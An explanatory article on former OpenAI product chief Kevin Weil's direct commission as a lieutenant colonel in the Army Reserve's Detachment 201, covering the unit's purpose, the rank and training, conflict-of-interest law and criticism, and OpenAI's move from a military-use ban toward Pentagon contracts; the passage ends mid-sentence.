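# Kevin Weil's commission in the US Army Reserve's Detachment 201

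## How an OpenAI executive became an Army officer

Kevin Weil became a lieutenant colonel in the US Army Reserve on 13 June 2025, while he was chief product officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Three others from the technology industry took the oath with him. Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the US military, and Andrew Bosworth held the same post at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Bob McGrew had been OpenAI's chief research officer and was by then advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. The four formed a new unit called Detachment 201, also officially known as the Executive Innovation Corps, whose members advise the Army part-time and keep their civilian careers.

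The ceremony took place in Conmy Hall at Joint Base Myer-Henderson Hall in Virginia, according to photo captions in the U.S. Army Reserve's *Army Reserve Soldiers front and center of Army's new Detachment 201* (2025). A photograph in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) shows General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff and most senior officer, administering the oath.

The Army announced the unit the same day in a press release, *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), which gave its purpose as to "fuse cutting-edge tech expertise with military innovation". The new officers were to work on "targeted projects" and help the Army adopt technology quickly and on a large scale. The Army hoped their example would persuade others in the industry to serve without giving up their jobs. It tied the unit to the Army Transformation Initiative, a reorganisation that had begun a few weeks earlier.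 According to DefenseScoop's *Army recruits officers from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir*, the initiative called for the Army to drop equipment it considered obsolete and buy more "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Army did not disclose how large the detachment would become.

Bosworth explained on X that the 201 in the detachment's name refers to a status code in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. A server returns 201 when a request has created something new.

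### The Reserve, the commission and the rank

The Army Reserve is the part-time federal force of the US Army. Its members usually hold civilian jobs and traditionally train one weekend a month and two weeks in the summer, though Detachment 201 has a more flexible schedule.

Most Army officers earn their commission, the formal appointment that makes someone an officer, through a military academy, a university training programme or officer candidate school. Weil instead became an officer by direct commission, an ordinary procedure in which the Army appoints a civilian for a professional skill it needs. The Army has long appointed doctors, lawyers and veterinarians this way.

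Weil's rank of lieutenant colonel was unusual for a direct commission. Most people who receive one start as captains or majors, Patty Nieberg reported in Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels*. A lieutenant colonel ranks one step above a major and one below a full colonel. Career officers usually reach the rank well into their second decade of service, and many then command a battalion, commonly 300 to 1,000 soldiers. For Weil and the three other executives, the rank reflected seniority in another profession, and Nieberg thought they were unlikely to command a traditional formation.

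Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, defended both the uniform and the rank in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). He said the law on direct commissions lets the Army count education and expertise towards a starting rank above lieutenant, and that the four had enough of both. They did not simply advise as civilians, he said, because they wanted to serve in uniform and because units respond differently to someone who wears one. Miller is a senior civilian in the Army, which gives the point about units some weight, but it does not explain why the four needed a rank above captain.

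The first four executives also seem to have received their commissions quickly. Eight months before Weil took the oath, the official in charge of the plan had not decided which branch of the armed forces they would join. After Weil's appointment, the Army cut the time needed to bring in a directly commissioned officer from more than 18 months to about six, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (June 2026).

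### Where the idea came from

The US defence department has drawn on civilian scientists since the Second World War. It also has advisory bodies, such as the Defense Innovation Board, that let people from industry offer advice without joining the military. According to Military Times' *Tech execs enlist in Army Reserve for new innovation detachment* (2025), Detachment 201 differed by placing senior executives in the Army Reserve as uniformed officers.

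The plan came from Sankar and Brynt Parmeter, the Pentagon's first chief talent management officer. Parmeter worked in the department's personnel office, and his duties included encouraging people to move between the armed forces and organisations outside government, MeriTalk reported when he was appointed. In a June 2025 column for WIRED, Steven Levy dated the pair's work on the idea to early 2024.

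Parmeter described the plan to the Wall Street Journal in October 2024. He wanted technology executives to join as reservists in middle to high positions and work on cybersecurity and data analysis, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *‘Help Us Solve Our National Security Problems’*. He hoped to start by the following September and recruit thousands over the coming years. He did not expect to send them to the front, saying, "It's not like, 'Put down your keyboard and pick up a rifle.'" Miller, however, later called the officers "deployable assets" who could come under fire.

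The detachment started earlier than Parmeter had planned and was far smaller. The Army swore in the first four officers about three months ahead of his target and added three more a year later: Dane Knecht of the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. The Army has called the first group a "pilot cohort".

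Parmeter was recruiting in a friendlier climate than his predecessors had. Many start-ups had long been wary of selling to the military, but by 2023 investors were putting more than $35 billion a year into venture-backed defence projects, up from $2 billion in 2013. Parmeter told the Journal that in the mid-2010s nobody would have started a conversation by mentioning work for the Pentagon.

Sankar was involved in the scheme from the start. He told the Journal that he would be "first in line to join", and he was already helping Parmeter look for candidates. In 2024 he published the "Defence Reformation", a treatise of about 4,000 words, which argued that the American arms industry had consolidated too far and needed more competition (Euronews, 2025). He described the country as in a state of undeclared emergency. Palantir was by then an established supplier to the Pentagon, so a senior executive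 at one of the Army's contractors was helping to choose its new technology advisers.

Levy reported that Sankar recruited the other three without an open call for candidates. The four men's careers suggest that he drew on professional connections, since each man shared a present or former employer with at least one of the others. McGrew had worked at Palantir before he went to OpenAI, where Weil also worked, and Weil had earlier worked at Facebook, Bosworth's employer since 2006. Recruiting through such a network is a quick way to find people whom someone trusted can vouch for, but it leaves out equally qualified people whom nobody in the network knows.

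Soon after the first four officers joined, the Army presented the scheme as open to applicants. Later in June 2025 a spokesman, Major Matt Visser, told Task & Purpose that people with the right qualifications could apply. By the following summer the Army was describing a centralised application process and a selection from "applicants".

### Why Weil said yes

In August 2025, Weil told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on the podcast *Open AI Insider on GPT-5, AGI & the Great AI Race* that his involvement began with a phone call from Sankar, who was discussing the programme with senior Army leaders. Weil praised the Army for taking a risk on "some crazy people like us". Unlike some of the others, he already held a top-secret security clearance.

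Weil accepted that he could have done similar work as a consultant, but argued that the four officers would be more useful inside the Army because they would understand how it works and soldiers would treat them as part of the team. He said he had respected the Army before, but that wearing its uniform alongside people who risk their lives gave him a sense of responsibility he had not had as an outsider.

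His other reason was China. He told Diamandis that having the "best models in the world" does the United States no good if they go unused while the Chinese military builds inferior ones into everything it does. Many American officials would agree. The belief was also convenient for an OpenAI executive, since the company sells such models and the Pentagon was a customer. Concern about China and commercial interest are compatible motives, and the interview provides no way to separate them.

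Bosworth wrote on X that he had accepted his commission "in a personal capacity". The Army commissioned the four men as individuals, which supports his account, and one of them, McGrew, had already left OpenAI.

### Weil's career and his departure from OpenAI

Weil trained as a physicist and became known for managing consumer products. He led product development at Twitter and then at Instagram, and he also worked at Facebook. He later joined Planet Labs, a company that photographs the Earth from its own satellites. The Army Reserve's captions from the ceremony list his expertise as artificial intelligence, scaling technology platforms, satellites and geospatial technologies. His work at OpenAI doesn't account for the last two, so his job at Planet Labs probably explains part of the Army's interest in him.

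Weil joined OpenAI in mid-2024 through Sam Altman, its chief executive. The two had been friendly for years, and Weil usually called Altman when he was thinking of changing jobs. Altman had once introduced him to nuclear fusion companies, and Weil nearly joined one. This time Altman suggested OpenAI. Weil recalled that his reaction after meeting a few people there was "I will work for free."

As OpenAI's chief product officer, Weil decided what the company built for its customers and oversaw the teams that built it. His products were ChatGPT and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Weil told Diamandis that his job covered only these products. Other executives ran research, which develops the models, and the construction of data centres. The Army had therefore recruited someone who knew how to turn a new model into a product for hundreds of millions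 of people, while McGrew brought experience of running AI research.

Weil later gave up the product job to become vice president of OpenAI for Science, the company's effort to apply its models to scientific research. On 17 April 2026 he announced that he was leaving OpenAI after nearly two years. Bill Peebles, who ran the video-generation project Sora, announced his departure the same day. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported both departures alongside a wider reorganisation of OpenAI's products and a string of earlier exits. That June, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published an interview with Weil, *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (Weil, 2026), which introduced him by his two former OpenAI posts and mentioned no new employer.

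Weil's commission never depended on his job at OpenAI, so leaving the company did not in itself cost him his rank. On 10 June 2026, eight weeks after he left, the U.S. Army named him among the members of the first cohort and described him as OpenAI's former chief product officer. The Army had updated his description and gave no hint that he had left the unit, but it was listing the people it commissioned in 2025 and did not say who was still serving. Weil's own profile on X still gave the rank in July 2026. Given both sources, he was very probably still a lieutenant colonel in the Reserve that summer. No later public statement by Weil or the Army has settled whether he remains one.

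## What the role requires and what the unit has done

Weil's commission required about three working weeks a year. Levy reported in WIRED's *What Big Tech’s Band of Execs Will Do in the Army* (2025) that the four officers would serve roughly 120 hours and could work some of them remotely, a perk that other reservists do not get. A year later, Stan reported a minimum of 112 hours in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (2026). The terms probably had not changed, since the two figures equal 15 and 14 eight-hour days. A reservist on the traditional schedule serves about 38 days a year.

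According to Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, an Army spokesman, in Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026), the three executives who joined in June 2026 signed up for eight years as Individual Mobilization Augmentees. The military assigns these reservists individually to active organisations instead of to a reserve unit that trains together. Howard was describing the newcomers' contract, but if Weil signed the same one in 2025, it runs until June 2033, long past his time at OpenAI.

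A part-time officer of Weil's rank with no previous service would earn roughly $10,000 a year, depending on the hours, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). Sankar promised to give his pay to Army Emergency Relief, a charity for soldiers and their families. Weil had sold at least $15 million of Twitter shares in 2014 and 2015, so Army pay is unlikely to have influenced him either.

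### Training and deployment

Reports differ on the training, partly because the Army changed its account. Before the ceremony, officials told Task & Purpose that the four would attend the Direct Commissioning Course, a six-week programme at Fort Benning in Georgia, and take the Army Fitness Test. Three days after the ceremony, the outlet corrected its story to say they would do neither. Colonel Dave Butler, General George's spokesman, instead described up to two weeks of instruction, some of it online and some at Fort Benning. It covered physical fitness, marksmanship and "basic soldier tasks" such as how ranks work and how to wear the uniform. Many directly commissioned officers take the six-week course, but not all do.

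Later that month, Military.com still could not determine whether the four had to meet the usual fitness and shooting standards. The Army planned to teach the four about fitness and marksmanship but did not require them to pass the fitness test, which mostly reconciles the early reports.

An August 2025 press report, quoted by the blog The Million Dollar Way in *Detachment 201* (2025), stated that the executives had "since undergone basic training". This almost certainly refers to the short course, not the basic combat training for enlisted recruits, which takes about ten weeks. Fewer than nine weeks had passed since the ceremony, and Weil had a full-time job at OpenAI.

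The Army was stricter with the second group. Howard told Task & Purpose that the new officers must meet every requirement of the Direct Commission Course. They have to pass annual fitness tests, qualify with a weapon, and train in first aid and in protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack. The Army's only concession was to let them do part of the course online. Howard did not say whether Weil and the other three officers from 2025 now have to pass the same tests.

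The statements about deployment can both be true, though they look contradictory. In June 2025 the Army said it would not send the four into battle, according to WIRED. Miller's remark to DefenseScoop about "deployable assets" came in January 2026. The four are full members of the Army Reserve, and reservists can receive orders to deploy. The Army's 2025 assurance described its plans for them and did not change their legal status. Miller was also defending the decision to put executives in uniform, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. The Army's published summary of the first year mentions no combat deployment.

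### The rank and the reaction to it

Lieutenant colonel was the highest rank the Army could give Weil without involving the Senate. Congress passed a law for 2019 that let the armed forces commission civilians directly at ranks up to colonel, but the Senate must confirm colonels, Military.com reported. The outlet also wrote that lieutenant colonel is "often the bare minimum rank to enter the room" at the Pentagon, among generals and high-ranking civilians, though it is a senior rank in an ordinary formation.

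This suggests that the rank was chosen to give the executives access. An adviser who starts as a captain, as many directly commissioned officers do, might never meet the people he is supposed to advise. Access explains the rank better than the education and expertise Miller cited, which would have justified making the executives majors just as well.

Some veterans resented the executives' commissions. Tom Arnhold, a retired lawyer and judge who served 24 years in the Kansas Army National Guard, called such commissions "unfair and unwise" in a July 2025 Miami Herald article, *The Army just turned 4 Big Tech execs into instant officers*. Arnhold himself was directly commissioned as a first lieutenant and took 19 years to reach colonel. In that time he attended around 200 weekend drills, deployed to Bosnia and took years of military courses. He wrote that the average lieutenant colonel is 39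 and has served for 16 years, and he compared the four executives' rank to the commissions that wealthy men once bought in the British Army.

Arnhold worried mainly about morale, because a major with 15 years of service would be outranked overnight by someone who had never attended a military school. Arnhold also asked what would happen if such an officer had to take charge in an emergency, though this objection is weaker against advisers who are unlikely to command anyone. He supposed that they could not pass the Army Fitness Test, which is doubtful for Weil, who runs ultramarathons of up to 100 miles.

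Arnhold wanted to cap direct commissions at captain and attract specialists with bonuses. The Army already pays bonuses to some doctors, and a psychiatrist can receive up to $600,000. But bonuses would probably do little to recruit multimillionaires, so his proposal amounts to doing without people like Weil.

His column is one veteran's opinion, and nobody has published a survey of serving soldiers' views. The nearest thing is Military.com's interviews with nearly two dozen people, including defence analysts, congressional aides, and Army and Pentagon officials from mid-grade officers to senior brass. They strongly supported bringing skilled technologists into uniform, but nearly all criticised how the Army had introduced the scheme. Their main concern was business ties with the Pentagon, not the rank.

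Weil seems to have expected the resentment. He told Levy in WIRED that he was "still a little bit sensitive to the title" because so many people had given their lives or their careers to the Army, and that he wanted "to earn the title." Levy, who has known Weil for years and was sceptical of the scheme, found him humble about it. Soldiers of lower rank must still salute the new officers, and Butler admitted that the four had "a bit of work to do" before they could return a salute crisply.

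### What the detachment has worked on

The Army recruited the four before it had settled what they would do. On the day of the ceremony, Butler spoke of "broader conceptual things like talent management", meaning how the Army finds and trains people with technical skills, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025). He did not expect the officers to work on large purchases or established weapons programmes. Later in June the Army still had not spelled out their tasks, and Military.com described the Army as finding talented people first and creating jobs around them.

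In a hypothetical example Parmeter gave WIRED, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific is planning how to meet threats in the region over the next five to ten years. He asks Detachment 201 for advice on how advances in machine learning are likely to change the security situation by then. Parmeter thought the officers might also take on more immediate questions, such as how soldiers could use new tools to understand what is happening on a battlefield.

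Most of the work the Army later reported concerned production and equipment. In June 2026 the Army credited the first four officers with "strategic counsel" that had influenced several projects, including the analysis of data on munitions supply chains and investment in the "organic industrial base", the Army's name for its own arsenals, depots and ammunition plants. The officers also contributed to early strategies for autonomous systems and defence against drones.

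Miller had been a little more specific in his January interview with DefenseScoop. He said the officers had spent time with units, in uniform, to learn what was going on. They helped the Army work out how to place software developers in operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, which the Army uses to try out new technology. They identified the supply chains that matter most for munitions, so that manufacturers could produce them faster. They also looked at how to adapt the methods behind self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots.

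These accounts do not show how much difference the officers made. The Army used the word "influenced" to describe their role. Task & Purpose understood that they had helped build tools for analysing the munitions supply chain. Stan quoted the Army describing "collaborative advisory and brainstorming sessions", which sounds more modest. When DefenseScoop asked for more detail, a spokesperson repeated the list from the press release. The Army has published no recommendation by the officers and no estimate of money or time saved.

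Judging by the hours, the modest description seems nearer the truth. Four officers who each serve the minimum of 120 hours a year contribute 480 hours in total, about twelve weeks of one full-time employee's work, and some of that presumably went on training. Even if they served more than the minimum, they seem unlikely to have done much detailed work on four or five large subjects. But an experienced executive can save an organisation from an expensive mistake in a single meeting, and the Army may have wanted that kind of help.

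Nothing in the public record connects Weil to a particular project. Miller singled out only Sankar, saying he had been very helpful on talent management, the subject Butler had mentioned at the start. None of the published projects clearly depends on the expertise in satellites and technology platforms that the U.S. Army Reserve saw in Weil. Weil spoke to Levy within days of the ceremony, when he had no work to describe, and did not answer Military.com's request for comment that month.

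Weil told WIRED that the military has plenty of uses for AI that don't involve killing. The first-year projects only partly support him. Software developers can help a division with logistics or maintenance, but a faster munitions supply chain is meant to give soldiers more to fire.

### Why advisers need a uniform

Levy's main objection in WIRED was that the executives might have given the same help while remaining civilians. Technology workers could already join the Defense Department full-time for up to two years through the Defense Digital Service. Parmeter acknowledged that a "trusted adviser" programme also let civilians work on military projects, part-time or full-time. He called it useful but said that "in this case, we wanted to go beyond that".

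Weil and Miller both answered that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform. Weil told Levy that on an exercise "it's different that we're wearing the same uniform, having taken the same oath". The argument is plausible, especially for time spent in the field. A uniform helps a lieutenant colonel less on a video call from California about the next decade of machine learning. Miller confirms that the officers spent time with units but doesn't say how much.

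Parmeter and Butler also pointed out that the Army had directly commissioned a leading railway executive in 1917, the president of General Motors in 1942 and the head of a gas and electric company in 1944. Levy replied that all three had served full-time during world wars. Butler had a partial answer in his interview with Breaking Defense, saying the Army used to recruit such people in wartime and was now doing so "ahead of wartime so that we can prepare and deter". That addresses the absence of a war but not the difference in hours. Leaving a company to run military production is a very different job from advising for three weeks a year.

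Parmeter also pointed out that many reservists already work in the technology industry, and claimed that they include some generals at Google. Levy doubted that any of them had started as senior officers or had permission to serve partly from home. If the Reserve already has experienced technologists who know the Army well, it could have asked them first, and may not have needed Detachment 201. The best reason for looking outside is probably that these reservists may not have run companies or products on the scale that Weil had.

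Katherine Kuzminski, who studies military personnel at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave Military.com a different justification. In a war in the Indo-Pacific, she said, the United States would "need to tap more people like this", and she extended the idea to logistics experts from UPS and FedEx. A commission has an advantage here because the government can order a reservist to active duty, whereas a consultant can decline. This would matter mainly in a crisis, and the benefit would be greater if the officers had trained properly beforehand. The first cohort's two-week course was poorly suited to that aim, though the fuller requirements of 2026 are an improvement.

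### The second cohort and the Navy's unit

The Army swore in the detachment's second cohort of three officers on 10 June 2026, after shortening the commissioning process, and placed them in its cyber branch. Howard told Task & Purpose that candidates need at least ten years' experience and a record of growing organisations. The three officers had no projects yet because the Army was still reviewing their financial disclosures.

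The Army has also opened direct commissions to younger technologists with three to five years in the industry. They enter as lieutenants or captains and work in operational formations or on a commander's staff. Their ranks are within the limit Arnhold proposed, and they could eventually do more of the Army's technical work than the executives do.

The Navy started a similar scheme the same week, promising people from industry a faster route to direct commissions in the Navy Reserve (Ceder, *Navy to commission tech leaders as officers for Navy Innovation Unit*, 2026). Task & Purpose observed that the notice read much like a job advertisement. The Navy wanted early employees of start-ups or people who had delivered successful products at scale, and planned to judge them partly on open-source software, patent applications and published research.

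Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary responsible for Navy personnel, described the Navy Innovation Unit at a conference that Harper covered in *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (2026). By November, the Navy was pairing 15 existing reservists who work at Silicon Valley companies with ten newcomers, mostly founders and chief executives. The newcomers enter as lieutenant commanders or commanders, equivalent to majors and lieutenant colonels in the Army.

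The Navy adopted the Army's idea of giving outsiders senior rank, but it gave them colleagues who already know the service. It also recruited publicly, whereas Sankar had found the Army's first officers privately. About 300 people applied for the ten places after the Navy posted notices on social media.

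## How conflicts of interest are handled

Weil advised the Army while working for OpenAI, a Pentagon supplier in which he had a financial stake. In June 2025 he held OpenAI stock options that could be worth several hundred million dollars if the company went public, according to Task & Purpose. He also held close to $7 million of shares in Planet Labs. OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of his commissioning ceremony.

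### What the law forbids

The main safeguard is the U.S. Code's *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), a criminal law that Congress passed in 1962. It forbids anyone working for the executive branch to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which he knows he has a financial interest. The interests of his spouse, minor children and employer count as his own, as do those of any organisation he directs and any company with which he is negotiating a job. Giving advice counts as taking part, so an officer can break the law without making any decisions.

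An officer usually complies by recusing himself, which means staying out of the matter and telling his supervisor why. If he fully discloses the interest and it seems too small to affect his work, the official who appointed him can instead waive the ban in writing. Waivers are rare, according to *An Ethics Guide for Special Government Employees, Including Consultants and Experts* (2024), which the DoD Standards of Conduct Office wrote for part-time civilian advisers. Anyone may request a copy of a waiver, but no waiver for Weil is publicly known.

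Section 208 applies to civilians and reserve officers, but not to enlisted soldiers. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 202. Definitions*, a reserve officer on active duty solely for training counts as a "special Government employee", the category for outside experts who work for the government at most 130 days a year. One who volunteers for a longer period of active duty counts as a full officer. The definition doesn't mention every kind of part-time duty, but this matters little here because section 208 covers both categories. Weil's commission therefore put him under much the same conflict law as a civilian consultant.

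Section 208 restricts only what people do "as a Government officer or employee", so it did not stop Weil from working off duty, as an OpenAI executive, on the company's sales to the Pentagon. Under two related laws, a special government employee may not represent a company before the government on a contract, or another matter with named parties, if he worked on the same matter in his official role. Once he has served more than 60 days within a year, he may not represent the company on any such matter pending in the Pentagon. The ethics guide counts any day with substantive work as a full day, so Weil's 120 hours or so would take him past 60 days if he worked them in daily sessions of less than two hours.

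The Pentagon's Joint Ethics Regulation also treats reservists differently off duty, applying only when they use their military title, position or authority, according to the DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Clarification of Application of JER* (2014). It covers a commander who asks for donations on unit stationery, for example, but not a reservist who merely wears his uniform to collect a civilian award. On this reading the regulation left Weil free to discuss OpenAI's products with a Pentagon buyer as an OpenAI executive, but not as Lieutenant Colonel Weil. The buyer would probably have known his rank anyway. The 2014 advisory is also non-binding, and the directive behind the regulation was in force only until May 2024, according to the office's *Archived DoD Ethics Issuances*.

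### The Army's safeguards

Howard gave DefenseScoop the Army's fullest list of safeguards in June 2026. They begin with a confidential financial disclosure, OGE Form 450, which lets ethics officials compare an officer's investments and outside jobs with his Army work. Military lawyers review the forms and can order reservists to sell investments, according to *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield* (Mayes-Osterman, USA TODAY, 2025). Because the forms are confidential, outsiders do not know what Weil declared or whether he had to sell anything. Sankar seems to have kept a large stake in Palantir. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* put his stock and options at more than $200 million in June 2026.

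The officers must also take ethics training every year. *Regulatory Compliance & Notice* (2025) lists 14 principles that such training covers, including a ban on using non-public government information in financial transactions. The training may not be demanding, since civilian advisers can meet the initial requirement by reading the Pentagon's nine-page guide, which includes three practice questions, and signing a certificate. In one question, the correct answer is that an adviser who owns $16,000 of stock in a company may not evaluate its contract. A limited exemption covers stock worth up to $15,000, but according to the guide, even a holding that small could look like a conflict. The Army has not said how long Detachment 201's training takes.

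The legal review of each task is probably the most important safeguard, because it can prevent a conflict before the work starts. Sankar told Mayes-Osterman that he could work only on subjects where he had no conflict, "as determined by lawyers". He ended up working on recruitment and talent, which he called "a safe space for me". Miller confirmed to DefenseScoop that Sankar could not deal with AI programmes in his reserve role. Visser listed the other three officers' subjects as autonomy, "human performance" and the organic industrial base, but did not say which officer would work on which subject.

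Legal review also protects the officers. An adviser who relies in good faith on an ethics official's advice will usually avoid punishment, according to the DoD Standards of Conduct Office. Much therefore depends on how cautious the Army's lawyers are, and their opinions on Detachment 201 are not public.

Howard's last two safeguards were that recusal is mandatory in "any matter affecting the financial interests" of the members, and that they are "legally barred from the vendor selection process". But the Army selects vendors late in the buying process, and an adviser can influence what it thinks it needs long before then.

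### The Army's statements in 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Army did not mention conflicts of interest when it announced the detachment. Later in June 2025, it told WIRED that there was no conflict and that the officers would have no say in contracts. But the Military.com article *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* reported that the four would continue their business dealings with the Pentagon and that there was "virtually no systemic oversight" of possible conflicts. A year later, Howard said recusal was mandatory.

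The two accounts probably concern different jobs. Military.com seems to have meant the executives' work for their companies, which Weil could continue at OpenAI, while Howard was describing their work for the Army. This is uncertain because Military.com did not say which job it meant and quoted nobody saying that the four would not recuse themselves. DefenseScoop made the distinction even less clear by summarising Howard's rule as "mandatory recusal from business dealings".

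The Army probably did not introduce recusal between the two statements, and seems mostly to have explained its rules better. Section 208 already applied when the first four officers joined, regardless of what the Army told reporters, and by July 2025 the Army was describing the disclosure forms and legal checks. None of the rules it described in either year barred an executive from taking part in his own company's sales to the Pentagon.

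### Three tasks Weil might have received

How these rules affected Weil would have depended on what the Army asked him to do. For example, if a general had asked him in autumn 2025, when he worked at OpenAI and held its stock options, to compare OpenAI's model with two competitors' models for a planning tool, he would have had to refuse. A contract is a particular matter, and his job and his options each gave him a conflict of interest. Taking part would have been illegal even if he had recommended a competitor. The ban on vendor selection would also have excluded him.

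Advice on munitions supply would normally have been acceptable, because OpenAI does not make shells and a shortage of explosives does not directly affect its revenue. But the U.S. Army described the detachment's work in this area as data analysis, for which AI companies sell software. Weil would have been close to choosing a vendor if he had recommended buying an AI system, and Planet Labs might have profited if he had suggested monitoring factories by satellite. The lawyers would have needed to review the task again as it changed.

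Conflicts are harder to judge when the advice concerns general AI strategy. If the general had asked whether every headquarters should use large language models, OpenAI would probably have gained from a yes, but section 208 would have applied only if the question was a "particular matter". Federal ethics regulations extend that term beyond named companies to small, identifiable groups, such as the firms in one industry, but exclude broad policies that affect a large and varied group. Few companies make the most advanced AI models, so a recommendation to buy them might well be covered, while a recommendation to train more soldiers in data analysis would not be. Advice on how machine learning will affect security in the Indo-Pacific, an example Parmeter gives, would probably be allowed too, though it could influence years of spending.

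This limit makes sense because a ban on all advice that might affect one's industry would exclude most people who know the industry well. But it leaves a large gap for Detachment 201, whose main purpose is to give broad advice on technology. Howard said its members concentrate on high-level strategy in areas such as cyber and AI (Baker, 2026, *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*). His recusal rule covers "any matter", not just particular ones. Taken literally, it would bar a member with a large stake in an AI company from much of the work he described.

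The Army avoided this problem with Sankar by keeping him away from AI. It has not said whether it did the same with Weil. If it did, it prevented the conflict but gave up much of the expertise it recruited him for. If it did not, he could legally have given the Army advice that also helped OpenAI.

### The complaint to the inspector general

On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the four appointments. MeriTalk's *DoD Faces Conflict of Interest Questions Over Army Innovation Picks* (2025) describes the fund as a political action committee. The fund addressed its letter to Steven Stebbins, who was acting inspector general for most of that year, according to the Department of War Office of Inspector General (2026).

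The letter argued that the officers had a "clear financial interest" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI and might use their positions or non-public information to help their employers. It compared the appointments to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox". The group wrote that the Pentagon had already awarded more than $1 billion in contracts to Palantir and its subsidiaries, and that OpenAI and Meta had agreements of their own. The group could not find figures for executive pay at OpenAI.

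In the passages MeriTalk quoted, the group describes a risk but does not accuse anyone of a specific violation. It also overstated the officers' authority when it wrote that they would be "overseeing" the military's use of AI, since they only advise. Its point about adoption is stronger, because an executive can benefit from the Army's enthusiasm for AI without being involved in a contract, and section 208 is least effective in such cases. Shannon French, a professor of military ethics, made a related criticism, telling Mayes-Osterman she thought the AI companies' own hype was driving the change more than military need was.

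The Army has published no reply to the letter, but it answered similar criticism three weeks later in USA TODAY. The Army said the executives' corporate ties were no more problematic than those of other reservists, some of whom work for defence contractors. Dru Brenner-Beck, a retired Army lawyer who had advised the Army's inspector general, told the newspaper that the four had "blatant conflicts of interest".

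Both can be right, because the law allows people with conflicts to serve if they stay out of the affected matters. The Army's comparison is still weak, since an engineer at a defence contractor who serves in the reserve on weekends rarely advises the Army's leaders on his employer's industry.

Several officials told Military.com that the appointments could damage relations with competing contractors and make future contracts look like favouritism. Recusal only partly solves this problem, because competitors cannot check the confidential forms or the lawyers' opinions.

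No investigation or finding by the inspector general has become public. In June 2026, The Next Web still reported only that the group had asked for an investigation.

### Loyalty to the Army at the company

Levy raised the opposite risk in WIRED, that an officer's loyalty to the Army might influence his decisions at his company. He noted that OpenAI prohibited customers from using its models to harm people or develop weapons, whereas the Army wanted technology that would make it more lethal. An executive who had sworn an oath to the Army might see such a prohibition differently. Levy also expected the companies to benefit from what their executives learned inside the Army. The ethics rules forbid advisers to use non-public information for private gain, but an executive cannot forget what he knows about the Army's needs when he plans his company's next product.

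Weil answered that his service was a personal matter. That accurately described his commission but did not address whether it influenced his judgement. His remarks to Diamandis about the uniform suggest that it had some influence. Parmeter effectively accepted that serving would influence the officers and called this an advantage, because they would bring a wider perspective to their companies' decisions about AI. Levy was not reassured, since Parmeter had also said he wanted "an Oppenheimer-like situation", referring to the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

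Army recusal cannot address this risk, because it protects only the Army's decisions from private interests. Only OpenAI could have kept Weil out of its decisions about military customers and usage policy, and it has not publicly described any arrangement to do so.

### Weil's interests since leaving OpenAI

When Weil left OpenAI in April 2026, the company's interests stopped counting as his employer's, though any shares or options he kept would still be his own financial interest. He has not said publicly whether he kept any. Separately, Section 1117 of the defence act for 2022 bars Pentagon personnel from contracts and other matters with named parties that involve a former employer for two years after they leave that employer. For Weil, the bar would run until April 2028 if he is still serving. It does not cover broad advice on AI.

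In July 2026 Weil joined the board of Stoke Space, a company near Seattle that is developing a fully reusable rocket. Mullick (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Kevin Weil joins Stoke Space board as rocket startup grows* that the company's investors include the US government and that demand for launches is growing partly because of military satellites. Stoke seeks defence business, and in March 2025 the US Space Force added it to the companies that can compete for some national-security launches. Section 208 treats a company's interests as those of its directors, so Weil would have to recuse himself from any Army work on a contract that Stoke might win.

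Weil's own start-up, Warp Sciences, has a weaker connection to defence. It announced $215 million in funding in October 2026, at a valuation of $865 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Warp is building an automated American laboratory to make and test variants of promising drug molecules, work that drugmakers often send to China. It intends to sell to drugmakers and has announced no defence business.

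A Pentagon decision could still affect Warp's prospects. In June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, the main Chinese company in this business, to a list of firms it considers linked to China's military. A judge blocked the listing in August. If the Army asked Weil for advice on the case, he would have to decline, because the listing could bring Warp customers.

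## OpenAI's path from a military-use ban to Pentagon contracts

OpenAI had already dropped its ban on military use when Weil joined in mid-2024. By the time he left in April 2026, it had agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. His commission fell between those two events, so it could be seen as part of the same change of policy.

### The ban and what replaced it

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* revealed the change within days, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI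 systems* reproduced screenshots of both versions.

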